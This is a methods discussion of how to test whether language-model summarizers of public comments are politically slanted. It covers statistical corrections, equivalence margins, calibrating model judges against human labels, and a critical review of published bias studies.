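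Lowering the temperature can reduce the noise between runs but distort the gap that the experiment measures. Suppose a model keeps the opponent's $3,000 figure in 60% of summaries and the supporter's in 70%, a gap of ten points. At a temperature of zero, it might keep both figures every time, and the gap would vanish. If the shares were 45% and 55%, it might always drop the opponent's figure and keep the supporter's, and the gap would grow to 100 points. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, and recommends averaging repeated runs at the temperature the researcher wants to study.

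A comparison with a known answer can reveal faults in the scoring or analysis. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, included such a comparison in a study of whether ways of making a model cheaper to run also made its output worse. Kaplan ran the unmodified model twice on each of 220 prompts, so the average difference between the paired scores should be zero except for chance. It was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.08. The differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94, which indicates how much noise there would be when measuring a real effect.

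To check the analysis in a mirrored experiment, the experimenter summarizes each left-wing comment twice, randomly labels one summary "left" and the other "right", and runs the whole analysis. The experimenter then repeats this with the right-wing comments. A clear gap in either test can't come from politics, so it probably means the analysis has a mistake.

Checking that the experiment can detect a slant is just as important. Kaplan included two modified models that earlier work had shown to have lost quality. Both losses showed up in the scores in the right order, though they were about twice as large as predicted. An experimenter could instead instruct the summarizer to hedge right-wing comments, then check that the hedging score rises for those comments. If it doesn't, a zero gap in the main experiment is very weak evidence that the summarizer has no slant.

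The noise floor for one pair is different from the uncertainty of the average. With run-to-run noise of 0.16, a gap of 0.06 in a single pair is unremarkable. But an average gap of 0.06 over 349 pairs, with an overall spread of 0.20, has a standard error of only about 0.011, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Correcting for several outcomes

The more outcomes an experimenter tests, the more likely at least one will seem to show a slant by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real slant, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Testing five models on four scores each already takes 20 tests.

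Holm's method reduces the risk of reporting a slant that arose by chance when the experimenter tests several measures. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for fidelity, 0.030 for hedging and 0.200 for word share. Fidelity passes because 0.012 is below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Hedging fails because 0.030 is above 0.05/2, or 0.025. Without the correction, the experimenter would have reported a slant in hedging too.

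The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, not the chance of having any. It compares the second-smallest of three p-values with 0.05 × 2/3, or 0.033, so the hedging result would count as significant. Holm's method suits a small number of main outcomes that could support a public accusation of bias. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for a broad search, such as testing 40 issues to find a few that deserve closer study.

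Either correction works only if it includes every test the experimenter ran. *evalci (2026)*, a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to all the comparisons, not just those a user might be tempted to report. The experimenter can also reduce the number of tests by naming one main score for each outcome in advance. Kim and colleagues first ran a single test on an index that combined four measures, and examined the individual measures only after that test showed an effect. Their index ignored the direction of each difference, but a test for slant should keep it so that random errors on opposite sides can cancel out.

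### Showing that a summarizer is even-handed

The result from the 40 diner-style pairs was not significant, but that doesn't show the summarizer is even-handed. The interval included a gap of 12 points, which could matter a great deal. A vendor could make a slanted summarizer look even-handed by testing only a few pairs, because a small experiment is unlikely to produce a significant result.

The mistake is common in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result. An experiment can't show that a gap is exactly zero, but it can show that the gap is too small to matter.

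To show that a summarizer is even-handed, the experimenter fixes a margin before the run, such as three percentage points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of 0.03 or more, one for a gap favoring the left and one for a gap favoring the right. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the summarizer is even-handed to within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −0.03 and 0.03. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test uses 5% at one end.

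The invented results below show the four possible conclusions. The first experiment has one run per twin and the others have five.

| Pairs | Mean gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.060 | −0.002 to 0.122 | 0.008 to 0.112 | Undetermined |
| 200 | 0.008 | −0.011 to 0.027 | −0.008 to 0.024 | Even-handed to within the margin |
| 350 | 0.060 | 0.045 to 0.075 | 0.048 to 0.072 | Slanted to the left |
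| 2,000 | 0.015 | 0.009 to 0.021 | 0.010 to 0.020 | Slanted to the left, but within the margin |

The last result is possible because, with 2,000 pairs, the experiment can detect a real slant that is too small to matter by the standard the experimenter chose.

Showing that a summarizer is even-handed takes slightly more pairs than detecting a slant as large as the margin. For 80% power, Lakens's formula replaces 1.96 + 0.84 with 1.645 + 1.28. With a margin of 0.03 and the same noise as before, the experiment needs 381 pairs with one run per twin, or 186 with five. These counts apply if the true gap is zero, and a small real gap within the margin would require more pairs.

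The margin is the most debatable part of the test, because a wide one lets almost any summarizer pass. Kaplan chose 0.3 points on the seven-point scale as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, partly because smaller differences hadn't seemed noticeable in pilots. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation (2026)* used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which was about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so readers could apply a different standard.

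*Relative Bias (2025)* sets its margin according to how much bias scores vary across a group of comparison models. This can show that a model is unusual, but it is a poor way to show that a summarizer is even-handed. If every comparison model favors the left by ten points, a new model with the same slant will pass. The margin also grows when the comparison models disagree more, even though their disagreement has nothing to do with how much slant an agency should accept.

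For rulemaking, it makes more sense to base the margin on how much information officials would lose. If each comment has six claims, a fidelity gap of 0.03 means that the summaries drop 0.18 more claims per comment from one side, or 180 more in a docket with 1,000 comments from each side. An agency that finds this unacceptable should choose a smaller margin and run a larger experiment. Hedging and word share need their own margins because a gap of 0.03 means something different for each score. To call the summarizer even-handed overall, the experimenter has to show that the gap on every main score is within its margin. Holm's correction isn't needed because each additional test makes this claim harder to establish.

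Bayes factors are another way to tell whether an effect is absent or there is too little evidence to judge. They compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. Kim and colleagues counted a factor of 3 or more as support for an effect and a factor of one third or less as evidence against it. The commenter's occupation had a statistically significant effect on summary length (p = 0.008), but the Bayes factor was 0.16, so the data were about six times as likely under the model without an effect. However, a Bayes factor doesn't show whether the gap is small enough for an agency to accept. An equivalence test with a justified margin is more useful for that.

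## Choosing human or model judges

Every score in a mirrored experiment comes from a judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model. The judge decides whether a summary kept a claim or added a hedge. People are slow and expensive, so experimenters often give most of the judging to a model. This is risky because if the judge makes more mistakes about one side than the other, the scores can show a slant that the summaries don't have.

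### How a judge can invent slant

Suppose that half the sentences in a summary are left-wing and half are right-wing, and a model judge labels each one. It recognizes 90% of the left-wing sentences but only 80% of the right-wing ones, and it labels the other 20% left-wing. It therefore reports this share of left-wing sentences:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55

The judge has added five percentage points to the left's share. Scoring more summaries won't remove this error, since it favors the same side every time. Mirroring the corpus won't remove it either. If a perfectly proportional summarizer gives the left 70% of one summary and 30% of its mirrored version, this judge reports 69% and 41%. The formulas for a mirrored corpus then give a slant of 0.05 and a majority effect of −0.06, when the true value of both is zero. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the summarizer leans left and also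 favors whichever side is smaller.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, also works for model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form:

True share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

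Here a "positive" is a sentence that the judge labels left-wing. The true positive rate is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 0.20, so the correction recovers the right answer:

(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50

The experimenter can learn these two rates only by having people label a sample of sentences and comparing their labels with the judge's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this sample a calibration dataset. It has to be fairly large. With 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing sentences, uncertainty about the two rates alone could shift the corrected share by about seven percentage points in either direction, which is more than the five-point error the correction was supposed to remove. Reducing the uncertainty to two points would take about 1,250 sentences from each side.

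The correction also works badly when the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J before trusting a corrected score. J is the share of positives the judge gets right, plus the share of negatives it gets right, minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that guesses, and 0.70 in the example. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, usually worked better. It starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to make that average more precise.

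### Why each side needs its own correction

A judge may also score fidelity more accurately for one side than the other. Suppose summaries keep 70% of the claims from each side. The judge correctly credits 95% of the kept left-wing claims but 85% of the kept right-wing ones, and wrongly credits 10% of the omitted claims on both sides.

| | Claims really kept | Judge's report | After one shared correction | After separate corrections |
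|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 69.5% | 74.4% | 70% |
| Right | 70% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 70% |
| Gap (points) | 0 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 0 |

The shared correction, which uses the judge's average rate of 90% for both sides, makes the false gap bigger. Only separate corrections remove that gap, so the experimenter needs enough human labels from each side to estimate that side's error rates.

Fiedler found the same danger when comparing two models instead of two political sides. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and other models judged whether the answers were correct. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, the result of one comparison was wrong about which model was more accurate, with high confidence. An experimenter who assumes that a judge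 is equally good with both political sides could get the direction of a slant wrong in the same way.

### How closely model judges agree with people

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on judging summaries of public opinion. Zhu and colleagues collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions offered two opposing positions, on subjects such as tariffs, refugees and government health insurance. The other five were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then wrote 750 summaries.

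A separate group of 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people assigned to each. Every judge first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same opinions, summaries and instructions, and checked whether the models' scores matched the human scores.

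Agreement between model and human scores was weak, with correlations never exceeding about 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Larger models did better, reaching about 0.30 to 0.35 for representation and policy approval. Showing GPT-5 five examples raised one measure of its correlation for representation to 0.42, but its correlation for informativeness was only 0.12.

Some of this disagreement may come from variation among human raters. Each person rated the summary from the standpoint of their own opinion, and only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so it is unclear how closely a second person with the same opinion would have matched the first. If two people's ratings would correlate at only 0.5, a model that correlates with people at 0.4 is doing reasonably well. Questions such as "does the summary mention the two lost workers?" leave less room for taste,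 so models may agree with people better on the narrow scores that a mirrored experiment needs.

To get a better judge, Zhu and colleagues trained DeliberationJudge, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, on 3,600 of the human judgments. On the other 900, its average correlation with people was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It took about 0.03 seconds per judgment, while most of the other models took more than eight.

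But this advantage largely disappeared on new subjects. Zhu and colleagues collected fresh opinions and ratings on cellphones in schools and flexible work, and the correlations fell from 0.38–0.49 to 0.05–0.23. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also did worse on these subjects after training on the original ten. An experimenter who trains a judge on the minimum wage therefore can't assume it will work on gun control.

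A judge with a low correlation may still be usable for measuring slant. If its errors are random, they cancel out over many mirrored pairs, so the experimenter mainly needs more pairs. A judge with a much higher correlation could be worse if its few errors all favor one side. Zhu and colleagues did not report whether DeliberationJudge was equally accurate for left-wing and right-wing opinions, which an experimenter would most need to know.

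### Why a minority gap is not a partisan gap

Zhu and colleagues used DeliberationJudge to score summaries from 18 models. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 for the weakest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. The larger concern was how the models handled minority opinions, which Zhu and colleagues defined in two ways.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented people who answered yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content, regardless of how participants saw their own views. The average gap for these opinions was 0.03 on tariffs, 0.04 on AI, and about 0.036 across all ten original questions. For randomly chosen groups of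 the same size, the gap was only about 0.001.

Holding a minority opinion is different from being on the left or the right. For the tariff question, the program took the most unusual tenth of opinions separately from people who expected good effects, people who expected bad effects and people who were neutral. One participant supported tariffs, as many others did, but for the very rare reason that they might restart conversations about race. A summary that omits this reason neglects an unusual argument, and it could just as easily neglect one against tariffs.

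On any one issue, a model that neglects the minority side can still look slanted unless the experimenter mirrors the corpus. Zhu and colleagues did not mirror theirs, so their results are not evidence of partisan slant.

The judge may also have caused some of the minority gap. DeliberationJudge was trained on ratings in which most opinions were presumably ordinary, so it may be worse at recognizing an unusual opinion in a summary. The random groups show that group size did not create the gap, but they can't rule out this kind of judging error. People would have to read the unusual opinions alongside the summaries to rule it out.

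The study's introduction also lists order bias among its findings, but the test in its appendix found none. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarize lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, then compared representation scores from the start of each list to the end. The scores fluctuated without rising or falling consistently. The test would miss an effect that disappears when averaged over groups of 20 positions, so its result isn't a reason to stop counterbalancing.

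### Perceived slant: the text or the reader

Using people as judges avoids many of these problems, but people have political leanings too. In the largest study of how Americans perceive political slant in language models, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed people answers without revealing which models had written them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 head-to-head judgments of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

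Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. Results may differ for newer models.

The study rated answers, not summaries. When asked whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba chose abolition. People can judge the slant of such an answer by reading it alone. To tell whether a summary has changed the slant of a comment, a judge also needs to see the original, because a summary of a fiercely left-wing comment should sound left-wing.

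Perceived slant depends on both the text and the reader. Both parties agreed on the direction of the slant, which suggests that people were responding to something in the answers. But Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did in the same models, so part of the measurement came from the readers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports the same pattern in a later round covering models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant, but Democrats still saw some in three of the five major models.

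A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans keeps its partisan mix from biasing the result. Suppose summaries of left-wing and right-wing comments are equally fair, but readers rate the treatment of their own side 0.4 points too low on a five-point scale. In a panel that is 70% Democratic, the average rating drops by 0.28 points for summaries of left-wing comments and by 0.12 for summaries of right-wing comments, so the summarizer seems unfair to the left by 0.16 points. In a balanced panel, both averages drop by 0.20 points and the false gap disappears.

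A balanced panel cancels out partisan bias only if readers in both parties are equally protective of their own side. If Republicans take off 0.6 points and Democrats 0.4, the panel will report a gap of 0.1 against the right even when the summaries have no slant. The experimenter should therefore report each party's ratings separately. A slant that both parties see is much more convincing than an average gap that comes mostly from one of them.

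Even a balanced panel can reward bad summaries. Westwood and colleagues found that instructing models to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and people considered them better. Such wording may improve an answer to a question about the death penalty. But if a model used it to summarize a comment that flatly opposed the death penalty, readers might call the summary neutral even though it misrepresented the commenter. Hall also acknowledges that readers' idea of neutrality may conflict with the facts. Ratings of perceived slant are therefore useful as an extra outcome, but they can't replace scores for fidelity and hedging.

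### When nearly everything looks centrist

A judge can also hide slant by calling too many texts neutral. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote summaries of about 100 tokens each for 1,000 news articles. The articles were split evenly between left, center and right, according to labels from AllSides, which rates political bias in the news. One prompt asked for a faithful summary, and the others asked for one from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing perspective. A single model, Gemini 3 Pro, then labeled every summary left, center or right.

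The table shows how often the judge's label matched the perspective that the prompt requested.

| Summarizer | Left prompt | Centrist prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

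When the label didn't match a left or right prompt, it was usually "center" and rarely the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this center-collapse and suggest that safety training may make the models too cautious to write partisan text.

The judge could have caused some of the collapse. In another part of the study, the models labeled 12,000 full news articles, and all the commercial models, including Gemini, used "center" too often. Gemini's agreement with the AllSides labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.205, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of left, center and right articles, that is about 47% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge that calls partisan articles centrist would probably call their summaries centrist too.

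This matters most for the faithful summaries, which are the closest to what an agency would want. For the first five summarizers in the table, the judge's label matched the original article's label 41% to 44% of the time. The judge got only about 47% right when it read whole articles, so most of the mismatches could have occurred even if the summaries had fully preserved the articles' politics. The AllSides labels may also explain some mismatches, since they are coarse and can miss how an article frames a particular issue.

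The judge alone can't explain these results, though, because it labeled 95% of Grok's left-wing summaries as left but only 12% of Qwen's for the same articles. Grok must have written more recognizably partisan text. The comparison between summarizers is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that their summaries are centrist.

Every model in the table scored lower for right-wing summaries than for left-wing ones, which is harder to explain. The models may be worse at writing from the right, or Gemini may be worse at recognizing right-wing writing, like the judge that missed 20% of right-wing sentences. The summaries had no human labels, so neither explanation can be ruled out and the correction formula can't be applied. If people from both parties labeled a few hundred of the summaries, the answer would probably be clear.

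### An early warning from 2024

Researchers had already found similar problems in older models. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's labels with human ones on news articles about 1,022 events, with a left, a center and a right article for each event. The model labeled about 60% of the left-wing articles "center", roughly six percentage points more than for right-wing articles. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a left-wing lean, because the model more often treated left-wing views as neutral.

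The lean varied a great deal by topic. GPT-3.5 was much more likely to call left-wing articles centrist in coverage of President Obama's policies, but it more often called right-wing articles centrist when the topic was media coverage of the Trump administration. A judge that seems balanced on average could therefore be badly unbalanced on the issue an agency cares about.

Telling the model to be unbiased reduced the difference between the two sides from six points to one, but the share of partisan articles it identified as partisan also fell, from 15% to 7%. The model became more even-handed mainly by missing nearly all the bias on both sides, so experimenters should check a judge's accuracy as well as its balance.

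Lin and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 continue partisan articles and then label what it had written. It labeled about 70% of its own text "center", compared with about 15% under methods that matched the text to existing articles or counted partisan words. They take this as a sign that the model treats its own writing as objective. The evidence is only suggestive, because no person labeled the text and the other methods may have missed centrist writing. Still, it raises concern about *Left, Right, or Center?*, where Gemini 3 Pro graded its own summaries as well as the others.

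### A judging protocol

The experimenter should start by hiding whatever the judge doesn't need to know about the source. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that models coding political statements read them as more favorable to immigration when they carried the name of Austria's left-wing Greens, and less favorable when they carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party. An earlier experiment found that human coders made the same mistake, but only with parties at the extremes. Labels about authorship matter too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of stories and chose the first one 78% of the time when it was labeled as written by a person and the second as written by a language model. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first story 62% of the time.

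The experimenter can easily remove names and parties, but usually has to keep the commenter's position because the judge needs it to check fidelity. When the judge is only measuring hedging, the experimenter can hide the position too. For example, the judge could count the hedges in "the commenter takes a position on the wage, claiming that it might affect staffing" without learning which side the commenter took.

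The judge then needs its own mirrored test. The experimenter writes pairs of summaries with the same flaws on opposite sides and checks whether the scores match. For the diner owners, one summary could end "claiming that low pay might have led to staff losses" and the other "claiming that high payroll costs might have led to staff losses". Both add two hedges. If the judge consistently finds more hedges in the right-wing versions, the difference is the judge's own slant, measured without human labels. A hedging gap of 0.05 in the main experiment means little if the judge produces a gap of 0.04 on equally hedged summaries. Whenever the judge compares two summaries side by side, it should also see them in both orders.

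These pairs should include stance flips. *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism* (Kaeberlein and Alikanhi, 2025), a small study, found that a model-based rating tool did not reproduce the ratings of six people. The tool gave the same score to an article that dismissed sexism and racism as arbitrary ideas and to one that explained why sexism and racism were wrong, perhaps because both articles used the same words. A judge with that weakness would miss a summary that reversed a commenter's position.

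The experimenter should use judges from at least two model families and make sure that no model is the only judge of its own summaries. Hall objects to studies in which Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to measure political bias, because a model may be unable to detect a bias that it shares, and the public is unlikely to trust a company's grades for its own product. Using a different company's model addresses the conflict of interest, but both models may still make the same errors. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, most of the commercial models agreed with each other much more than with the AllSides labels, so three of them could agree on the same mistake.

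Many studies still use one model judge. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the political neutrality of summaries with only Qwen-3-32B and left a survey of human experts for future work. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested whether models favor particular countries in international conflicts, is a better example. Its main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and it tested no Anthropic models. The judge had to support each score with quotations and name the country that any inconsistency favored. The researchers then had GLM-4.7, a judge from another model family, rescore every pair of responses. They also repeated the scoring with the countries' identities hidden and compared the main judge with human annotators. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the countries made little difference. These results are reassuring for this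 judge and task, but a judge that treats countries evenly could still favor a political party.

Finally, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions on every issue. Each sampled claim should go to one person from the left and one from the right, neither of whom knows what the judge decided. If the experiment covers 20 issues, checking 50 claims from each side of each issue means people must label 2,000 claims. With error rates like those of the judge in the first example, this would estimate the corrected average to within about two percentage points. The result for a single issue would be uncertain by about ten points, so the check would catch only a serious failure on that issue. If the judge fails on an issue, people should score all of that issue's summaries themselves. The experimenter should decide whether to switch to human scoring before looking at which side the summaries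 favor.

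## Results from matched and stance-balanced statements

The two studies closest to a mirrored experiment gave models political statements from both sides and tracked how the models handled them, but neither asked for summaries. One had models write news articles from sets of opinions, and the other had them polish people's social media posts.

### News articles from ten opinions

Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, tested whether models would reflect the mix of opinions they received. They built their dataset, PublicViews, from TwinViews-13k, the collection of machine-written left-right pairs. They kept the 31 topics with enough pairs, which left 7,923 pairs, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each side of each pair into one explicit and one implicit first-person statement, for a total of 31,692 statements. On abortion rights, the explicit right-wing statement is "I strongly oppose abortion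 and support strict legal limits to protect life." The implicit one is "I think society should do more to defend those who cannot speak for themselves." The 31 topics cover fewer than 31 issues because "Abortion", "Abortion Rights" and "Reproductive Rights" are listed as separate topics.

For each topic, Yoo and Shin randomly drew a set of ten statements at each of five left-right ratios (1:9, 3:7, 5:5, 7:3 and 9:1). They did this once with explicit statements and once with implicit ones, shuffled the order, and gave each statement a speaker's name, from Alex to Julia. Seven models each wrote five articles from every set, for a total of 1,550 articles per model and 10,850 overall.

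GPT-4o scored the articles. A left-wing headline counted as −2 and a right-wing one as +2, and the article's overall narrative counted the same way. Each person quoted faithfully moved the total one point toward their own side, while each person whose position was reversed moved it three points toward the new side. A negative total made the article left-wing, a positive total made it right-wing, and only a total of zero made it neutral.

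The main measure compares how each side fares when it is outnumbered:

Minority contrast = Pr(left article | left minority) − Pr(right article | right minority)

If a model writes a left-wing article 30% of the time when the left is outnumbered and a right-wing article 20% of the time when the right is outnumbered, the contrast is 0.10. A model that treats both minorities alike has a contrast of zero. When there are no neutral articles, the contrast is exactly twice the slant from the earlier mirrored-corpus formula, so a contrast of 0.254 corresponds to a slant of roughly 0.13.

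The table also includes a separate test, in which each model chose between a left-wing and a right-wing statement 1,116 times.

| Model | Chose the left-wing statement | Minority contrast | 95% interval | Neutral articles at 5:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 0.254 | 0.181 to 0.326 | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 0.161 | 0.099 to 0.226 | 16.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49% | 0.071 | 0.020 to 0.122 | 8.1% |
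| Mixtral 8x7B | 73% | 0.063 | −0.009 to 0.134 | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 0.037 | −0.009 to 0.084 | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.025 | −0.019 to 0.068 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | −0.008 | −0.058 to 0.043 | 6.8% |

DeepSeek's model and GPT-3.5 clearly favored the left. Mistral Small also favored the left, but much less, and the intervals for the other four models include zero. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the five articles from each set used the same ten statements and came from a single response, so they were not independent.

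The choice of topics may also have contributed. Yoo and Shin told the models that they could write articles for or against each topic. Nearly all the policies among the topics are ones the left supports, such as gun control, labor unions and universal basic income. The death penalty is the clearest exception. A model that preferred to write in favor of whatever topic it was given would therefore seem to lean left.

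### Why so few articles were neutral

Even when the opinions were evenly split, only about 11% of the articles were neutral on average. This is weak evidence that models distort balanced input, because the prompt asked for partisan articles. It described the model as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage" and could omit interviews to reinforce a viewpoint. It also suggested that the articles could be "polarizing".

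The scoring rule made neutral articles even rarer. Headlines and narratives receive an even number of points and each quoted person receives an odd number, so an article that quotes an odd number of people can never total zero, however balanced it is. For example, an article with a neutral headline and narrative that quotes two supporters of a minimum wage increase and one opponent scores −1 and counts as left-wing.

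Yoo and Shin tried to rule out the prompt as a cause by showing that the articles split unevenly between left, neutral and right, and that the split differed between models. But a prompt that discourages neutrality would itself produce an uneven split. They could have tested the prompt by rerunning the same statements without its partisan instructions, as in the Grok audit.

### Quotations that changed sides

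Depending on the model, 33% to 38% of quotations reversed the speaker's original position. The share of these reversals that turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one ranged from 52% for GPT-4o to 67% for DeepSeek's model.

Dividing the flips on each side by the number of speakers quoted from that side is more informative, and Yoo and Shin's published counts make this possible.

| Model | Left-wing speakers flipped | Right-wing speakers flipped |
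|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 23% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 42% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 36% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 34% |

These rates are surprisingly high, since the prompt required exact quotes to be verbatim. They are also very close to what chance would produce. If a quotation's stance depended only on the mix of opinions in the set, and not on which person the article named, 50% of quotations would count as flips at a ratio of 5:5, 42% at 3:7 or 7:3, and 18% at 1:9 or 9:1. The average over the five ratios would be 34%.

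That doesn't prove the flips are false. In one of the paper's examples, a right-wing statement by "Hannah" becomes support for left-wing policies. But the match with chance suggests that names may have been mixed up, either in the articles or in the list of stances given to the judge. A summarizer that credits Alex with Brian's opinion has made a serious error, but a different one from rewriting Alex's opinion. Comparing the quotations with the original statements word by word would show which happened.

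This explanation would not account for DeepSeek's lean. About 61% of the quotations in its articles expressed left-wing opinions, regardless of who the speakers were, although the sets contained equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements overall.

Every model produced more flips from explicit statements than from implicit ones, with a difference of 11 for DeepSeek's model and 153 for GPT-3.5. This is odd, because a plainly worded position should be harder to misread. However, these are counts rather than rates, and the models may have quoted explicit statements more often.

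### How far the article results apply to summaries

An agency would ask its summarizer to report comments, not to use them to support its own view. This difference in instructions is the main reason not to treat the contrast as an estimate of slant in summaries. The same models might treat the two sides much more evenly under an ordinary summarization prompt.

The statements are also unlike real comments, as they are single sentences with no statistics or sources. GPT-3.5 generated the original pairs and rewrote them, and was also one of the seven models tested. Yoo and Shin acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have added a political lean during the rewriting.

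GPT-4o was both a subject and the only judge in the full experiment, so its near-zero contrast is based on its grades for its own articles. Two people checked its scoring on 150 articles, and agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of at least 0.96 on every part of the score. But Qwen2.5 72B wrote all 150 articles, and all were about immigration, so the check provides little evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy on other models' articles or other topics. According to the published judging prompt, the judge is also given a human label of each article's political bias. If GPT-4o had that label during the check, the agreement would be much less impressive.

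The results for DeepSeek's model and GPT-3.5 are good reasons to test those models' summaries for slant, but they can't show whether the summaries are slanted or by how much.

### Polishing other people's posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also ran the Grok audit, used a task closer to summarizing. They asked nine models to rewrite people's posts while keeping "the user's voice and meaning". Eight were open-weight models from families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and the ninth was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna.

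The researchers had the models improve tweets on six topics and turn single sentences on eight topics into posts. Abortion was in both groups, so there were 13 topics in total. All the texts were already labeled as for or against their topic. Each model rewrote each text five times with each of three prompts, such as "Make the following post more engaging".

The researchers measured each post's stance with five embedding-based classifiers. Each classifier compared a text with the average "in favor" text and the average "against" text on the same topic. Their combined confidence gave a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). The shift is the rewrite's score minus the original's. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry feminist tweet into a proud declaration, and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a shift of 0.261.

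The researchers then used a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements, to estimate the average shift for each language model and topic:

Shift = average shift + effect of original stance + effect of this post + effect of this prompt + noise

The statistical model includes an effect of original stance, so posts in favor and posts against can shift by different amounts. It also includes effects of the post and the prompt to account for the 15 rewrites of each text.

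For Gemma 3 12B, the average shift on tweets was toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, and all six shifts were statistically significant. Most of the other models showed similar patterns. The topics with a positive shift included abortion, feminism and Hillary Clinton, but also Donald Trump, so a lean to the left doesn't fully explain the pattern. It could partly come from models making posts sound more positive, since an enthusiastic rewrite may resemble support for the post's subject.

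Such a habit could also explain the shift on atheism, because posts against atheism are often religious and uplifting. In one published example, someone joked about being afraid of becoming a vicar. Gemma 3 27B's livelier version lowered the score from 0.231 to 0.061, further against atheism, although the writer's view of atheism hadn't obviously changed. The score measures the classifiers' confidence, which isn't quite the same as the strength of the opinion.

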